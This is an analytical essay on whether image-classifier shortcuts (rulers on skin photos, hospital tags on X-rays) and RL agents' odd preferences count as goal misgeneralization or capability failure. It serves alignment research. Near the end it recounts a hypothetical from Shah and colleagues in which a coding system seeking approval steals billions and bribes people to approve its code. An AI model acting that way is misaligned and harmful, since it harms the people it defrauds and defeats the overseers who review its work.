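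Boland and colleagues had nearly everything they needed for such a test. The networks they trained on marked images followed the planted signals almost perfectly. They had also set aside a fifth of the original training images, without marks, to train a separate network that would guide new ones away from the shortcut. They could have used those unmarked images to fit disease probes on the networks trained with marks, and compared the results with the same probes on a network that had not been trained on X-rays. This would have shown how much the networks trained with marks had learned about collapsed lungs.

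## Does it help to say that an image classifier has a goal?

Suppose a researcher fitted disease probes to the networks that Boland and colleagues trained on marked X-rays, and found that the networks contained good information about collapsed lungs. That would be strong evidence that the networks had retained competence, but people could still disagree about whether they had the goal of finding marks. Some critics think "failure of competence" already covers such cases, and others would rather say the networks have a mistaken belief.

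### Succeeding at rulers, failing at cancer

Hadshar argued in 2023 that it is often hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a loss of capability, and used the ruler classifier as an example. A system that has learned to call lesions with rulers malignant will fail to predict malignancy on more varied data, so in practice the wrong goal and the failed capability appear together.

As a conceptual point, this applies too broadly, because any system with a wrong goal will do badly at the right one. The CoinRun agent, for example, also fails at its intended task whenever it runs past a coin. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by attributing goals based on what a system does, and capabilities based on what it could do after a little retuning. By their definition, a classifier can fail to detect cancer in a new clinic and still be capable of detecting it.

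The objection is much stronger as a point about evidence, because nobody reported retuning the ruler classifier. In a game, an observer can often get evidence of an agent's goal without retuning it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on both the true goal and a proxy goal, although they never used the proxy in training. In a game where a mouse needs keys to open chests, they found the proxy hard to define, so they counted the keys the mouse carried. It could reach at most three chests in the relevant levels, so carrying more than three keys suggested that it put too much weight on collecting them.

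A high score for detecting rulers is much weaker evidence of the intended ability, so it does not resolve Hadshar's doubt. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires an agent to be robustly capable in the new setting, so that its failure is "not just a capability failure". This clarifies the definition, but someone still has to measure the capability.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, said in an interview quoted by Hadshar that researchers use the term "maybe more as a shorthand". They can see that a system's behaviour generalises coherently, but the system may just be following the wrong heuristic.

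Hadshar also concluded that if a badly wrong goal makes a system less capable, developers are unlikely to deploy it. This is doubtful in medical imaging, where the loss of capability may appear only on data unlike the training data, and few developers test on such data. FotoFinder's mole classifier was already on the market when Winkler and colleagues found that one scale bar made it flag every harmless mole.

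### Can a system without an optimiser have a goal?

Readers of the 2019 note that divided robustness into capabilities and alignment debated how the division applies to classifiers. One gave a misclassified picture of a panda as an example of a pure capability failure. On this view, a classifier has no objective of its own that could be wrong, because it runs no internal search for good actions. Another reader asked why the failure could not equally be a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

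The first view follows from a narrow definition, since the note covered only systems that search. Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can also occur without explicit search. The second reader's worry is harder to answer, because even a robot that misses its target through bad planning succeeds perfectly at some other objective, such as making exactly the movements it made.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They split behaviour into a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy π. A planner and a reward explain the behaviour if

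p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Watching the system in more situations does not help identify the reward, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy.

They were writing about inferring people's preferences, but the same reasoning applies to a classifier that follows only the ruler. All four descriptions predict the same answer for every photograph.

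| Supposed goal | Supposed competence |
|---|---|
| Flag rulers | Perfect |
| Flag cancer | Poor, because it treats a ruler as the sign of cancer |
| Avoid flagging rulers | Perfectly backwards, always choosing the worst answer |
| None | A fixed rule that ignores any goal |

The last two pairs look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest description does not rule them out. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and some of the strangest pairs are among the simplest. They concluded that people who judge one another's motives must share "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply.

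One participant in the discussion of the 2019 note replied that researchers can go beyond observing behaviour by experimenting with fine-tuning or prompting. This is a good reply, because the theorem is about what an observer can infer from a policy, and the imaginary networks A and B have the same policy but respond differently to retuning. The experiment still requires assumptions about how much retuning counts as light and which network to use for comparison. It also doesn't distinguish between the first two descriptions. Even if network A can recognise melanoma after retuning, it may have been "trying" to flag cancer all along, with a mistaken idea of what indicates it.

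### A wrong goal or an outdated belief?

Some shortcuts seem more naturally described as mistaken beliefs than as wrong goals. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, the odds of a pneumonia label were roughly 40 times higher for images from Mount Sinai than for images from the NIH. A model that uses the hospital as evidence is then predicting pneumonia as well as it can, and it makes errors later because the rates have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the limits on human rationality, which would make this error a lack of competence.

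The imaginary set of 1,000 skin photographs can be used to test this argument. Suppose a network classifies lesions by their appearance with 90% accuracy, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether a ruler is in the picture. The table gives the chance of cancer for each combination of signs in the training set and in the balanced test pictures.

| Signs in the photograph | Training set | Balanced pictures |
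|---|---|---|
| Ruler, lesion looks malignant | 95% | 90% |
| Ruler, lesion looks benign | 18% | 10% |
| No ruler, lesion looks malignant | 10% | 90% |
| No ruler, lesion looks benign | 0.1% | 10% |

The network that needs both signs follows the most accurate policy for the training set, which is to answer "malignant" only when both are present. To raise its accuracy on the balanced pictures from 70% to 90%, it would have to change its answer only for the third row. "Outdated belief" describes this network well, and probably also the pneumonia model trained at two hospitals, which still did fairly well within each hospital.

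The argument is weaker for a network that follows only the ruler, because using both signs would have been more accurate even in training. Correcting this network's "belief" about rulers would help only if it had something else to rely on, which network A has and network B lacks. Whether we speak of beliefs or goals, we still have to ask whether the network has retained competence.

"Outdated" also implies that the association once held among patients, but in the early COVID-19 collections, the perfect link between source and disease came from how researchers assembled the images.

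An experimenter can sometimes test whether an agent's mistake comes from a false belief by giving the agent evidence against that belief. When Shah and colleagues made the coin in CoinRun invisible, the original agent earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that it had only been hitting coins by accident. An agent that wanted the coin, but expected to find it at the end of the level, should have done better when the coin was visible. But this assumes that the agent could recognise a coin, which is again a matter of competence. An ordinary classifier receives no feedback after training, so it can't be tested in a similar way.

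A false belief can also contribute to both goal and capability failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and then plan how to reach them. An agent that wrongly judges a target reachable has misjudged its own abilities, and it may also favour a target it should have rejected. Reducing these errors therefore reduces both kinds of failure.

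### A preference for yellow

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It generally went to the gem, as if colour rather than shape defined its goal. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for the cause by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes.

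They measured skill separately from preference by counting steps. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one took 96, so they could tell whether an agent still moved competently, whichever object it chose.

The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the researchers made the line green, many preferred the line. This is probably because the agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that found its target through the red grid could easily detect the yellow gem but not the green line. An agent that used the green grid could detect both, and tended to choose the line.

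Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that background textures had caused the difference between the results for the red and green lines. With a black background, the results were much more alike. They then gave 100 new agents a choice between a red and a green line, and the agents split roughly evenly. Their preferences between the two lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly they favoured a yellow gem over a red line. The colour grid therefore explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which is inconsistent with relying on a single grid.

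The agents' apparent goal of reaching yellow things was thus partly an arbitrary result of how they detected their target. Most of them still moved through the maze well, so an observer could separate that skill from their choice of object. Detection is nearly the whole task for a classifier, so an observer has much less other skill to separate from an apparent goal.

The agents' preferences also changed with the random seed. If clinical models vary in the same way, a hospital that finds a shortcut in one version of a product cannot assume that a retrained version will have the same one. The result may not apply directly to clinical models, because the simple maze may not have been varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalisations, as the researchers acknowledged.

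### Competence and trying

Psychologists have long separated what a creature does from what it knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends the same distinction for machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they may drop toys because they control their hands poorly. Other failures do come from a lack of competence. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language, in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking, but Nim still failed to learn the grammar.

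One of Firestone's examples from image recognition closely resembles a shortcut. Many networks label an image of a cat with elephant skin texture as an elephant. When Geirhos and other researchers trained networks on images in which texture did not indicate the object, the networks classified by shape. Firestone concluded that the networks had been able to use shape, but that their earlier training had not required it.

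The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the new training set may itself have taught the networks about shapes. Failure after training can be more informative. Firestone describes nine networks that other researchers trained on abstract visual puzzles. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same. They had trained on that task, so a lack of relevant examples is a poor explanation for their failure.

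Harding and Sharadin offer a test of whether a model is "trying" to do a task, in a sense that implies no will or intention. The model's answer should change when a researcher changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Kevin, their imaginary judge of Ming vases, might really be sorting vases by condition. He would do well as long as the forgeries happened to be the worn ones, but he would mistake a worn, genuine vase for a forgery.

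To count as trying to detect cancer, a skin classifier must respond to a different lesion but not to an added ruler. A network that follows only the ruler does the reverse, so it never counts as trying. Harding and Sharadin would discard the answers a model gives without trying and count how many of the rest are right. This network would have no answers left, so the method can't distinguish network A from network B. Harding and Sharadin recognise this difficulty and suggest examining a model's internal states when it tries in only a narrow range of cases.

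Harding and Sharadin's account is more useful for FotoFinder's classifier, which distinguished moles from melanomas well in images without a scale bar. One can treat the bar as a condition that makes an ability hard to show, like bad lighting in the room where Kevin examines his vases. On that view, the classifier has the general ability but lacks what they call a "deployment-specific" ability in a clinic whose images all carry the most harmful bar.

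They also give retuning a more modest role than Shah and colleagues do. They say that a retuned network is strictly a new model, but if it needed very little computation to learn the task, that is indirect evidence that the old one already had the ability. This suits classifiers because a failed attempt at retuning can then count as weak evidence that the network lacked the ability, instead of settling the matter by definition.

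### What the label changes in practice

Whether we say that retraining corrects a goal or a belief makes little difference to the repair. Either way, the amount of retraining needed depends on how much competence the classifier still has.

The label might still help predict what happens as models grow. Another argument in the discussion of the 2019 note was that capability failures might disappear with scale while alignment failures get worse. Shortcuts do not fit clearly into either category. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a finite training set always leaves many rules that fit it, so models will keep generalising wrongly on some inputs even as models and datasets grow.

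Missing competence can also persist if a shortcut caused it. With 10,000 photographs from the same clinics instead of 1,000, the ruler rule would still be right 94.5% of the time. But the larger set would contain 550 exceptions instead of 55, and the network might learn more about lesions from them. Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale on goal misgeneralization as a question for future research.

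They also argue that competently pursuing a wrong goal can be worse than being confused. Their agent lost points by following the wrong bot, when moving at random would usually have scored about zero. A classifier can likewise do worse than guessing, as Palepu and Beam's network did when its symbols were misleading. But networks A and B give the same answers, so they would harm the same patients, and hidden competence would make no difference to those patients until someone retuned the network.

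The catastrophic cases Shah and colleagues imagine require abilities a mole classifier lacks. In one, a system that writes software learns to seek human approval of its code, so it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve everything. A classifier gives each picture a score and cannot plan to stop people from correcting its mistakes. Clinical shortcuts are good evidence that training can produce an unintended rule, but they are little evidence of what a system that can plan would do if it learned one.

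In 2023, Hadshar found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization, and all the known examples were demonstrations. The best-known imaging studies do not contradict this. Winkler and colleagues added scale bars to stored pictures, DeGrave and colleagues built their COVID-19 detectors for research, and neither study documented an injury to a patient. But such harm would be hard to document. Someone would have to notice a missed diagnosis, trace it to a shortcut, and then show that the network could have found the disease. Without that last step, a capability failure could equally explain the missed diagnosis.
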